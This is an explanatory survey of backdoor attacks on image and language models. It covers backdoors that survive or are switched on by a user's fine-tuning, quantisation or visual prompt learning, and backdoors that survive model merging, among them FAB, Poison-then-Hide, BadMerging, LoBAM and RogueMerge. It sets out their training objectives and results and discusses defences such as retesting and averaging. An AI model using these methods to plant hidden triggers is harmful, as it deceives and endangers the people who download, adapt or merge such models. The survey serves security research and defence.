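Part of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning may come from the learning rate. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports that LoRA works best at roughly ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. In one of its experiments, full fine-tuning had about the same effect as LoRA at eight times the rate. Comparing them at equal rates therefore puts LoRA at a disadvantage.

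### Learning rate

A higher learning rate weakened even a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the ASR of their full method fell from 100% to 65.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.1%. Reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 without changing the learning rate left the ASR at 99.7%. They suggest that a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down could be an effective defence.

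The learning rate probably also explains much of the difference between the two studies of Qwen2.5 agents. For the customer-service tasks, Boisvert and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001 and made two passes through at most 5,000 clean examples, or about 310 steps. Zhan and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005 for 3,000 steps. The rate multiplied by the number of steps, a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, is nearly 500 times larger in Zhan and colleagues' study.

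For the web-browsing tasks, Boisvert and colleagues used higher learning rates, between 0.00001 and 0.00002. But their clean data was the agent's original training data with the poisoned examples removed. The agent had already learned most of it, so the gradients from this data were probably small. The two studies also used different triggers and tasks, so the training settings may not explain the whole difference.

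### Amount and kind of data

Further training on clean data may do little to remove a backdoor if the learning rate is low or the model has already seen the data. Boisvert and colleagues increased their clean dataset from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, and the attack success rate (ASR) on customer-service tasks stayed above 90%. Zhan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 steps on data it had already seen, which lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%.

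New data worked much better. A further 3,100 training steps on 4,871 unseen records reduced a model's attack success rate from 17% to 2%. These records came from failed repairs and the earlier ones from successful repairs, so novelty may not be the only reason for the improvement. Zhan and colleagues did not establish that the agent still did its normal work as well after this extra training.

The best data for removing a backdoor depends on the backdoor. In tests by Cui and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean film reviews almost completely removed the rare-token backdoors from the two larger models, but adding the same reviews to later training helped P-Trojan survive. Freezing part of the model to protect what it had learned also kept P-Trojan's attack success rate at 100%.

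## Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

In some attacks, the published model contains a dormant backdoor, which doesn't respond even to its own trigger until a user unknowingly activates it by fine-tuning the model on clean data. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, trained a small Llama model to mention "McDonald" in its answers when the request contained the keyword "sudo". At release, it did so for 0.1% of requests with the keyword, the same as a clean model. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary programming exercises, it did so for 68.1%. For requests without the keyword, the rate was still 0.1%.

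### Simulating the user's fine-tuning

The attacker needs a model that behaves normally now but will show the target behaviour after training that hasn't happened yet. Most newer attacks get there by imitating the user. Let θ be the weights the attacker will publish, and F_k(θ) the weights after k ordinary fine-tuning steps on clean examples of the attacker's choice. The attacker looks for weights that minimise

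L_normal(θ) + λ × L_bd(F_k(θ))

The first term is low if the published model's outputs are close to a clean model's. The second term is the backdoor loss, measured on the simulated future model instead of the published one. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

In each round, the attacker fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for k steps and measures how well the trigger works on it. They then adjust the original weights so that the trigger will work better on the next copy, and discard the current one. Gloaguen and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds with 50 simulated steps each, which added 100,000 training steps. An exact adjustment would require tracing each original weight's effect through all 50 steps, so they approximated it by applying the copy's gradient directly to the original weights.

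Fine-tuning on clean data can switch on a backdoor because it lowers the backdoor loss whenever the clean and backdoor gradients have a positive inner product. An attacker building a persistent backdoor starts with a low backdoor loss and tries to keep it low, while one building a dormant backdoor starts with a high loss and arranges the weights so that the user's training lowers it.

### Latent and hibernated backdoors

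The earliest designs required a good guess about the user's data. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) described the latent backdoor, whose target class is missing from the published model. For example, an attacker might publish a model that recognises celebrities, expecting a company to adapt it to recognise its staff. The attacker collects photographs of one employee and trains the model so that a middle layer represents any face with the trigger as it represents that employee's face. They then remove the employee from the model's labels, so searching the labels can't reveal the target. When the company adds the employee as a label and trains the last layers, the model learns to give that label to every face with the trigger.

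This attack relies on the user freezing the layers that contain the backdoor. The attacker can recommend doing so in the model's instructions. In *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), the success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user trained every layer.

*Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that doesn't need frozen layers. The attacker repeatedly trains a model on clean images, then increases the mutual information between the gradients of clean and triggered images, and finally trains on triggered images with their correct labels to keep the trigger from working. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The higher it is, the more a training step on clean images teaches the model about the backdoor. In a test on handwritten digits, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.16% to 98.22% after fine-tuning.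 But the attacker's images came from the same collection as the user's, so the test doesn't show how well the attack works when the two sets of images are less alike.

### Attacks that need less knowledge of the user's data

FAB, an attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, doesn't require the user's dataset. They simulated the user's training with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. In most of their tests the input contained no trigger, so fine-tuning alone switched on the target behaviour. One model attacked this way, with 3 billion parameters, complied with 3.1% of harmful requests at release and 94.7% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. A clean model's rate rose from 4.4% to 24.2%.

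They also built a model that people might have good reason to download. It scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, compared with 42% for their clean version, and mentioned "McDonald" in 1.4% of its answers. After fine-tuning on medical questions, that share rose to 92.3%. They tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters because the simulation takes a lot of compute.

In *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues designed an attack on image models that doesn't even require the attacker to know the user's task. They planted a backdoor in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using ImageNet photographs to simulate the user's training. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on each of five other datasets, including flowers, food and pets. The attack success rate was at most 0.61% before fine-tuning and at least 99.16% after. On one of the datasets, fine-tuning reduced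 the success rate of an ordinary BadNets backdoor from 91.16% to 4.49%.

The attacker probably needs to know more than these results suggest. The target was the first class in each collection, and an attacker who knows nothing about the user's labels can't be sure they include a particular target. The trigger was also an optimised pattern, and the main results don't show how often it would fool a clean model after the same fine-tuning. Some of the 99% could therefore come from the trigger alone.

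### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues' attack plants a working backdoor and then suppresses it. It targets vision encoders, which turn images into representations that people use for many tasks. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of a clean encoder and optimises a trigger that works on those copies but not on the original. Next, they train the encoder on both the user's likely task and the backdoor. Finally, they train it on triggered images until some other class scores at least two points above the target class.

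Suppose the trigger adds 9 points to the target class's score and the suppression subtracts 12. If the user's training weakens the suppression to 3 points, the trigger adds a net 6 points and may decide the label. The two effects don't separate so neatly in real networks, but the measurements fit this simplified example. In a test on aerial photographs with 45 classes, the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time before suppression, 0.01% at release and 87.05% after the user fine-tuned all the weights.

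The attacker must anticipate the kind of task and the target class, and collect some similar images, but these don't have to come from the same collection as the user's. When the user fine-tuned on a different set of aerial photographs from the attacker's, the backdoored ResNet-50 switched to the target class on 87.46% of images from other classes. CLIP did so on 48.91%.

Jin and colleagues also retested older attacks on the first set of aerial photographs, again fine-tuning all the weights. The ASR afterwards was 22.40% for FAB, 12.30% for the hibernated backdoor and 2.26% for the latent one. The hibernated backdoor did better on tissue slides with only two classes, where it made ResNet-50 switch to "no tumour" on 63.26% of slides that showed a tumour, compared with 71.81% for Poison-then-Hide. The comparison left out Dormant Backdoor, so it doesn't show how that attack and Poison-then-Hide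 compare under the same conditions.

### BadBone

A user can also switch on a backdoor without changing any of the model's weights. In visual prompt learning, the user trains a border of pixels to put around every picture, and pairs each of their own labels with one of the model's existing labels. The backdoor in *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) needs both this border and a trigger, a white square of 10 by 10 pixels.

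The attacker first learns a border from stand-in data, as the user would. Keeping that border fixed, they train the model to give the target label to pictures with the trigger and correct labels to clean ones. They also include some of its original training images to preserve its ordinary accuracy. Two rounds of this process were enough.

After prompt learning, the attack success rate (ASR) for a ResNet50 network was 98.66% on CIFAR-10, 99.19% on photographs of house numbers and 96.92% on satellite images. Clean models scored between 10.68% and 22.96%. Before prompt learning, the trigger alone had an ASR of 0.10% on ImageNet photographs, the same as on a clean model. About one in a thousand of those photographs belongs to the target class anyway, so the trigger had no effect on the model's original task. This test didn't directly measure the trigger's effect on the user's task before prompt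 learning.

The attacker doesn't need the user's own pictures. When a similar public dataset stood in for CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was still 97.64%, and accuracy on clean pictures matched that of a clean model. With a dataset of faces labelled by gender, the attack success rate was 79.26%, but accuracy fell to 11.50%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. A user would have noticed this and discarded the model. The attack also assumes that the user pairs the labels as the attacker recommends.

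Yang and colleagues tried six published defences. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six backdoored models as clean. A third, MNTD, caught both versions of one network but mostly missed the other four models. Of the removal methods, NAD left ResNet50's attack success rate at 99.10%, and D-BR failed to remove the backdoor and cut a smaller network's accuracy to 13.94%. CLP removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure, but a clean version of that network reached only 54.10% in their main tests, so the lost accuracy may mostly have been the extra accuracy that came from the attacker's training.

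The backdoor's dormancy can't be the whole explanation for the clean scans, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* gives it as the reason. Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on models that already had a learned border and a working trigger. Scanning again after adaptation would therefore not have been enough to catch most of these models. Help Net Security also reports that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

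### Optimiser, learning rate, steps and data

A simulation covers only some of the ways a user might train a model. Gloaguen and colleagues varied the fine-tuning settings for a 1-billion-parameter model that mentioned "McDonald" without needing a keyword. The table shows how often it did so after fine-tuning on three datasets. By default, they trained all the weights for 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00005 and AdamW, a common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

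| User's settings | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate of 0.0001 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate of 0.00001 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Adafactor optimiser | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| SGD optimiser | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Doubling the learning rate almost eliminated the behaviour, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust. SGD probably failed to activate the behaviour because it hardly changes a language model at such a low learning rate. One term added to the objective requires the target behaviour to appear when random noise is added to the weights. Removing this term cut the behaviour's rate on medical questions from 43.6% to 10.8% under the standard settings.

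Dormant Backdoor depended much less on the settings. Its ASR stayed between 94.14% and 100% across three optimisers, learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.002, longer training and five ways of choosing which weights to train. These scores match those from an easier version of the test, in which the attacker had half the classes in the user's dataset, so they don't show whether the attack is equally stable when the attacker has only ImageNet.

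The user's dataset can matter as much as the settings. FAB barely worked when the user fine-tuned on Alpaca, the dataset used in the attacker's simulation, because Alpaca's normal answers train the model against the target behaviour. When Gloaguen and colleagues simulated other datasets, the attack was again weakest on whichever one they had simulated. Poison-then-Hide, by contrast, can fail when the user's dataset differs from the attacker's. When the attacker used house numbers, it switched 45.22% of images to the target if the user also trained on house numbers, but only 0.04% if the user trained on handwritten digits, although both tasks have the same ten labels.

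A user can't rely on an unusual optimiser or learning rate for protection, since an attacker could include more settings in the simulation.

### Testing the fine-tuned model

Security tests on the downloaded model don't cover the fine-tuned one, so the user has to repeat them on the version they will deploy and include inputs unrelated to the task they trained it for. Someone who fine-tunes a model on mathematics and then tests only its mathematics could easily miss advertisements in its other answers. FAB's behaviour appeared within a few hundred fine-tuning steps, so a short trial run may be enough to reveal it. If the behaviour also needs a secret keyword, the tester still has to find that keyword.

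Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one fine-tuned on the same data also helps. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even without an attack. The clean Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 4.4% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on programming exercises and 42.7% afterwards. The FAB version reached 89.9%, and the gap between the two models is better evidence of tampering than the increase alone.

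Models also need new tests after changes other than fine-tuning. Quantisation rounds a model's weights to save memory. When Gloaguen and colleagues quantised one FAB model to 4 bits, its rate of "McDonald" answers rose from 0.3% to 91.8%. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor that becomes active when the owner makes the model unlearn the training examples that kept the trigger from working.

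## Merging a backdoored model with clean ones

Merging a backdoored model with clean ones usually weakens the backdoor, because the merge scales down everything the backdoored model learned in fine-tuning. But an attacker who expects a merge can build a backdoor that survives it, without knowing which other models the user will add or how the user will combine them.

### Four merging algorithms

Simple averaging gives each of n models a merging coefficient of 1/n. People mostly use it for models fine-tuned on the same task. Task arithmetic, which suits models fine-tuned on different tasks, gives every task vector the same coefficient, typically 0.3, however many there are.

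TIES sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero before merging. If the remaining changes to a weight differ in sign, it keeps only the positive ones or only the negative ones, whichever have the larger total magnitude. For example, if three models change a weight by +0.10, +0.06 and −0.04, TIES drops the −0.04.

AdaMerging learns a separate coefficient for each layer of each model. It needs some unlabelled examples from the tasks, and adjusts the coefficients to make the merged model's predictions on them as confident as possible.

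### Why an ordinary backdoor fades

A toy example with a linear model shows what the coefficient does to a backdoor. Suppose the correct class normally leads the attacker's target class by 4 points. In the backdoored model, the trigger adds 10 points to the target class, which then wins by 6. If the clean models ignore the trigger, merging multiplies those 10 points by the backdoored model's coefficient:

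| What the user does | Coefficient | Points the trigger adds | Does it beat the margin of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the backdoored model alone | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Averages it with one clean model | 0.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Averages it with two clean models | 0.33 | 3.3 | No |
| Merges it by task arithmetic | 0.3 | 3 | No |

Real networks are not linear, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar collapse when they tested older attacks on merged image models. They used task arithmetic to combine six fine-tuned CLIP models. The attacker's model classified CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the others classified cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. A BadNets backdoor in the CIFAR-100 model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% before merging and 4.99% afterwards. The label-consistent attack fell from 89.49% to 0.68%. The best of the older attacks,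 which optimises its trigger during training, had an ASR of only 20.88% after merging.

### Averaging as a way to clean a model

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed using this effect as a defence. They fine-tuned five copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, each on data with 20% of the examples poisoned using a different kind of trigger. They then took simple averages of these models, with and without a clean one. The table gives the ASR for each trigger.

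| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models averaged | All five plus a clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
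| Words typical of the target label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column shows the best result a defender could reasonably expect. Even a clean model "fails" on many triggered reviews, partly because some triggers require rewriting the review, which can change its meaning. Averaging all six models brought most of the rates close to that level, while clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. Averaging with only one clean model was much less effective and left the rare-word backdoor working more than half the time.

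Averaging five backdoored models works as a defense because each has a different trigger, so each backdoor gets only a fifth of the weight in the average. If one attacker had supplied all five models and used the same trigger in each, the backdoors' effects would probably have added up.

The models in these averages were all trained on the same film reviews. Someone who downloads a suspect model may not find others trained on the same data, so Arora and colleagues also averaged the backdoored models with clean ones trained on other reviews. Adding a model trained on IMDb film reviews barely helped, leaving the ASR of the rare-word trigger at 99.5%. Adding one trained on Amazon reviews instead reduced it to 78.0%. Adding both models and a third trained on Yelp reviews reduced it to 13.1%, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

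Training time also affected the ASR. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through its data and its single clean partner for only three, the ASR after averaging was 67.3%, well above the other combinations. This fits the toy example, since longer training probably gives the trigger more points to lose. When all six models were averaged, differences in training time mattered little.

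The defence also worked on language models that write free text. Arora and colleagues tested it on a model from a competition on detecting backdoors. The model wrote a particular string in response to its trigger 98.5% of the time, and averaging it with one clean model cut this to 2.0%. In another test, on a model trained to misjudge texts containing a certain phrase, the ASR fell from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for a clean model.

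A user can only average models that share an architecture and perform the same task, so this defence is of little use for an unusual task. The attackers in these tests also hadn't prepared for a merge. Even RIPPLe, which Kurita and colleagues built to survive fine-tuning, failed when Arora and colleagues averaged the backdoored model with others.

### BadMerging

The merging coefficient shrinks the useful part of each task vector as well as the backdoor, yet the merged model still does its normal tasks well. One likely reason is that the base model already had much of the ability these tasks require. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CLIP averaged 59.09% accuracy on the six tasks before any fine-tuning, and merging raised this to 76.51%. An ordinary backdoor lacks this advantage because the base model doesn't respond to its trigger at all. BadMerging instead uses a trigger that the base model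 already responds to.

In the first stage, the attacker optimises the pattern in a small patch until the base model classifies almost any image with that patch as the target class. Ideally, the attacker would optimise the patch on a merge of the other contributors' models, but they can't see those models. The base model is a good substitute because task vectors for different tasks have little in common (their average cosine similarity was 0.042).

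In the second stage, the attacker fine-tunes the base model on clean images with correct labels and on patched images with the target label. The patch then works when the merging coefficient is 0, because it fools the base model without any contribution from the attacker's model, and when the coefficient is 1, because the attacker's model has learned the backdoor through fine-tuning.

The user will choose something in between, and the patch has to work there too. CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and as the coefficient rises from 0 to 1, the features of a patched image move gradually from one extreme to the other. The region that belongs to the target class can have a curved edge, so the features may start and finish inside it but leave it on the way. To prevent this, the attacker trains on mixtures of the two:

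mixed features = p × (features from the backdoored model) + (1 − p) × (features from the base model)

At each training step, p is a new random number between 0.1 and 1. Training lowers the feature-interpolation loss, which is small when the mixed features belong to the target class.

The toy example also shows why the attack needs both stages. Suppose the optimised patch adds 5 points in the base model but none in a clean model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, which has learned to classify those pictures more reliably. With a coefficient of 0.3, the patch's effect in the merged model is 70% of its effect in the base model plus 30% of its effect in the contributed model. The points in the table are invented, but the last column gives the ASR that Zhang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 under task arithmetic.

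| Attack | Points in base model | Points in contributed model | Points after merging (more than 4 needed) | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with feature-interpolation loss, ordinary patch | 0 | 10 | 3 | 21.76% |
| Optimised patch, clean contributed model | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 18.20% |
| BadMerging, with both | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | 98.14% |

The average clean accuracy over the six tasks was 76.39% with the BadMerging model and 76.51% with a clean model in its place.

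The patch can still work when the attacker's model is left out of the merge. When Zhang and colleagues merged only the other five models, all clean, the patch still sent 96.44% of CIFAR-100 images to the target class. The 18.20% in the table is for a merge with a clean CIFAR-100 model in place of the attacker's. A user who rejects a suspicious model should therefore either replace it with a clean model for the same task or avoid using the merged model for that task.

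### Attacking a task that someone else contributes

The CIFAR-100 results come from an on-task attack, in which the target class belongs to the task of the attacker's own model. In an off-task attack, the target class belongs to another contributor's task. The traffic-sign attack was off-task because the backdoored model had never been trained on traffic signs.

Off-task attacks are possible because of how CLIP classifies images. It compares an image's features with those of each class name and picks the closest match. A separate text encoder produces the features for the names, and contributors normally leave it unchanged when they fine-tune CLIP. The words "stop sign" therefore have the same features in every contributed model, so an attacker can train their model to give patched images matching features.

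The attacker doesn't know what other classes the task will contain, so they use 300 random class names as stand-ins. They optimise the patch and train the backdoor so that patched images match the target name better than any of the stand-ins. Pushing patched images as close as possible to the target name, without using stand-ins, also produced a backdoor, but it lowered the merged models' clean accuracy by an average of 3.43 percentage points, compared with 0.04 points with the stand-ins.

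The attacker also needs a few pictures of the target class; Zhang and colleagues used five. The base model may already classify these pictures correctly, which would leave no wrong label for the patch to change. The attacker therefore crops each picture at random and alters it slightly until the model misclassifies it, then optimises the patch to restore the target label.

The next table compares BadNets with BadMerging for two sizes of image encoder, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. The target in the off-task attack was one model of car.

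| Merging algorithm | BadNets, on-task, ViT-B/32 | BadMerging, on-task, ViT-B/32 | BadMerging, on-task, ViT-L/14 | BadMerging, off-task, ViT-B/32 | BadMerging, off-task, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 4.99% | 98.14% | 94.53% | 96.28% | 88.35% |
| TIES | 1.98% | 99.26% | 99.97% | 90.26% | 86.90% |
| AdaMerging | 3.77% | 99.48% | 99.21% | 95.03% | 88.21% |

The larger encoder was harder to attack, mainly in off-task attacks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at classifying images correctly despite a patch. The feature-interpolation loss mattered most on this encoder, where an ordinary backdoor loss performed poorly even with the optimised patch.

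Adding more models also weakened the attack a little. Under task arithmetic, the on-task ASR fell from 100% with two models in the merge to 92.52% with eight. The coefficient stays at 0.3 regardless of the number of models, so this drop must come from the other task vectors interfering with the backdoor. One contributed model can also carry several backdoors. With 15 backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class, the average ASR was still 96.5%.

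In the on-task attack, the BadMerging model responds to its trigger 100% of the time before merging, unlike models whose backdoors stay dormant until a merge.

### LoBAM and the size of the backdoor vector

BadMerging is much less effective if the attacker fine-tunes with LoRA instead of training all the weights. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on ViT-L/14 with task arithmetic. The on-task ASR fell from 98.56% with full fine-tuning to 57.33% with LoRA at rank 8, and the off-task ASR fell from 98.27% to 35.30%. They suggest this is because LoRA changes the weights too little. In the on-task attack, the distance between the malicious model's weights and the base model's was 129.37 with full fine-tuning and 5.30 with LoRA.

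Their attack, LoBAM, makes the backdoor bigger after training. The attacker fine-tunes two models with LoRA, one with the backdoor and one without, then multiplies the backdoor vector by a factor s and adds it to the clean model:

θ(upload) = θ(clean) + s × (θ(backdoored) − θ(clean))

A factor of 1 returns the backdoored model. Yin and colleagues searched for a factor between 4 and 10. If the attacker uses 5 and the user's coefficient is 0.3, the merged model contains 1.5 times the original backdoor vector, so merging no longer shrinks the backdoor. The factor doesn't change the size of the clean part of the task vector.

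Under task arithmetic, amplification raised the on-task ASR from 57.33% to 99.40% and the off-task ASR from 35.30% to 98.97%. Under AdaMerging, the same models had lower ASRs of 74.51% and 71.43%. AdaMerging sets its coefficients by how confidently the merged model classifies ordinary images, so it might give an amplified model less weight. But when every contributor used LoRA, LoBAM's ASR reached about 99% or more under AdaMerging too.

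Yin and colleagues also tried multiplying all the malicious model's weights by the same factor, and the ASR fell below 1% once the factor exceeded 2. They conclude that an attacker must amplify only the malicious part. But this test also scaled the base model's weights, which would break almost any network. It doesn't show what would happen if the attacker amplified the whole task vector but not the base model's weights.

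Amplifying the backdoor vector can make the uploaded model conspicuous. With an amplification factor of 6, LoBAM's weights were 57.03 from the base model, close to the 61.82 for clean models with full fine-tuning, but with a factor of 15 the distance was 158.45. If the other contributors use LoRA, their models are probably much closer to the base, and even an upload at 57 would stand out. Yin and colleagues measured the attack only by its ASR, so their results don't show whether the merged models still did their normal tasks as well as clean ones.

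### Keeping the consistent part of a backdoor

Merging many models for the same task makes the attack harder. A simple average of ten models uses a coefficient of 0.1, which in the toy example would leave the trigger with a single point. The nine clean models have also learned to classify the attacker's images correctly.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested BadMerging in this setting in *Backdoor Vectors*. When they merged one backdoored CIFAR-100 model with nine clean ones, the attack success rate (ASR) was only 27.29%. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, it was 84.01%.

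These results are worse than those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that BadMerging stayed above 90% when all the merged models did the same task. The trigger may explain the difference. For same-task merges, Zhang and colleagues optimised the patch on a clean model already fine-tuned for the task, whereas Pawlak and colleagues describe their triggers as optimised on the base model. A patch optimised on the base model has almost no effect on a clean CIFAR-100 model, which puts only 0.45% of patched images in the target class.

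Pawlak and colleagues made the backdoor stronger by removing the parts of it that vary from one clean model to another. The attacker fine-tunes several clean models on the same task and subtracts each from the backdoored model, which gives several backdoor vectors. For each weight, the attacker checks whether all of these vectors have the same sign. If they do, the attacker adds the values together, and otherwise sets the entry to zero:

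| | First vector | Second vector | Third vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| Weight B | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 | 0 |

If a change has the same sign whichever clean model the attacker subtracts, it is more likely to come from the backdoor than from random differences between training runs. Keeping only these changes produces a sparse backdoor vector, in which many entries are zero.

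This vector raised the ASR from 27.29% to 97.21% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.01% to 99.99% on ImageNet100. The merged model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 89.69%, compared with 89.70% without a backdoor. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen entries gave an ASR of only 35.93% on CIFAR-100, so the choice of entries mattered. Averaging the backdoor vectors without removing any entries gave 27.56%, hardly better than using one vector.

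The method also made BadNets more effective, although its fixed trigger has no effect on the base model. Its ASR rose from 0.2% to 12.23% on CIFAR-100 and from 0.26% to 29.45% on ImageNet100, though results varied widely between runs. An ordinary backdoor can therefore partly survive even a coefficient of 0.1, but a trigger that exploits the base model is still far more effective.

BadMerging's triggers all exploit weaknesses in the same base model, so their backdoor vectors resemble one another. For attacks on ImageNet100, Pawlak and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between BadMerging vectors and 0.47 between BadNets vectors. Adding a second BadMerging vector strengthened the first attack even when the two patches were in different places on the image, though the effect was weaker when the attacks had different target classes. Someone who merges models from two unrelated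 attackers could therefore end up with a stronger backdoor than either attacker planted. When Arora and colleagues averaged models, by contrast, the different backdoors diluted one another.

### Subtracting a task vector

Users sometimes subtract a task vector to make a model worse at something, such as producing toxic text. Subtraction also reverses the effect of an ordinary backdoor. In the toy example, subtracting the vector with a coefficient of 0.3 would take 3 points away from the target class instead of adding them.

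Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BADTV*, designed an attack that works whether the user adds a task vector or subtracts it. The attacker puts two backdoors in the vector, one for each case. To reduce interference between them, the attacker trains one on clean and triggered examples and the other on triggered examples only, and searches for a good balance between the two. Hsu and colleagues report near-perfect success rates on image models and on language models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. A user who subtracts a downloaded task vector should therefore be as careful about its source as one who adds it.

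### Why generated text is harder to control

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the attacker's label scores highest, but an attack on a language model may require the model to write a whole sequence of tokens. Each token depends on those before it, so small errors accumulate. If the attacker's text is eight tokens long and the backdoored model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it writes the full text 92% of the time. If merging lowers that probability to 90%, the model writes the full text 43% of the time, and at 50%, only 0.4% of the time.

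This is probably why, in Arora and colleagues' test, averaging with a single clean model removed the string-writing backdoor but left BERT's rare-word backdoor working 59.3% of the time.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also developed BadMerging, tested this problem on Llama-3-8B with a later attack, *RogueMerge*. They fine-tuned four separate copies of the model, one each for following instructions, solving mathematics problems, answering questions in several languages and answering medical questions, then merged them. The attacker supplied the instruction-following copy and wanted the merged model to write a particular web address whenever a prompt contained the word "GoodMagic".

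A backdoor planted by ordinary poisoned fine-tuning had an attack success rate of 100% before the merge and 0% after it. *Merge Hijacking*, an earlier attack on merged language models, also fell to 0%. It computes a backdoor vector in isolation and adds it to a clean model, so the attacker never checks whether the backdoor works under different merges. According to Zhang and colleagues, it was built for classification, and their test doesn't measure how well it works on that task.

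### How RogueMerge simulates a merge

RogueMerge trains the attacker's model on simulated merges, much as some dormant backdoors rely on simulated fine-tuning. The attacker doesn't have the other contributors' models, so the attacker stands in for them with a small change to the weights, chosen to damage the backdoor as much as possible. If the backdoor survives that change, it should also survive most real merges.

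Let τ be the attacker's task vector, c a merging coefficient and ε the change that stands in for the other models. The attacker looks for a τ that minimises

average over c of [ the highest L_bd(θ(base) + cτ + ε) for any ε no longer than δ ]

where L_bd is the backdoor loss and δ limits the size of the simulated interference. Each training round has three steps:

1. The attacker draws a random coefficient c from the range that people commonly use.
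2. They compute the gradient g of the backdoor loss and set ε = δ × g ÷ ‖g‖. This moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If g is (3, 4) and δ is 0.2, then ε is (0.12, 0.16).
3. They adjust τ so that the backdoor works despite this change, while the model still handles clean prompts well.

Random noise would be a poor substitute for ε. A model with 8 billion weights can change in so many directions that a random change is very unlikely to affect the backdoor much. Real task vectors also do little damage in the directions that matter most, since their cosine similarity with the backdoor vector averaged only −0.01. The attacker can therefore keep δ small and still prepare for real merges.

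The attacker's training prompts all come from one task, but people may use the merged model for many others. RogueMerge therefore also makes small changes to the numbers that represent each prompt and adds a penalty when those changes affect the backdoor loss. This should help the trigger work in prompts unlike the attacker's.

### RogueMerge's results

The table gives the ASR after merging, first for prompts like those the attacker trained on and then for prompts from other tasks.

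| Attack | Task arithmetic, attacker's task | Task arithmetic, other tasks | TIES, attacker's task | TIES, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Merge Hijacking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoBAM, adapted to text | 13% | 38.7% | 26% | 69.7% |
| RogueMerge | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99.3% |

LoBAM did better than the other older attacks, but amplifying the backdoor badly damaged the model the attacker would have to publish. On instruction following, a clean fine-tuned model scored 226% of the base model's result, compared with 232% for RogueMerge's model and 71% for LoBAM's. A user who compared LoBAM's model with the base model would have no reason to include it in a merge.

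Merges that included a RogueMerge model also did slightly better on ordinary tasks than clean merges. Under task arithmetic, the average score was 132% of the base model's with the RogueMerge model and 123% with a clean model in its place. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the clean prompts in the simulated merges, which train the attacker's model to combine well with others. Someone who picks models by how much they improve a merge could therefore choose the backdoored one.

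The attack success rate varied more on other base models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it was 73% for the attacker's task and 88.7% for other tasks. Over all prompts, it was 79.2% on Qwen3 and 100% on Granite3.3-8B.

The attack still worked when the base models differed. The researchers built the backdoor for the original Llama-3, then merged it with models fine-tuned from a version that had been further trained on astronomy texts. The attack success rate (ASR) was 84.3%, compared with 99.3% when the base models matched.

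RogueMerge varied the attacker's coefficient only between 0.25 and 0.4, and describes values as low as 0.1 as rare because such a model would add little to the merge. Such values are rare in merges across different tasks, but a simple average of ten models for the same task gives each model a coefficient of 0.1. The results therefore don't show whether RogueMerge's backdoors would survive the kind of averaging that Arora and colleagues recommend.

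## Models that pass tests alone and are backdoored once merged

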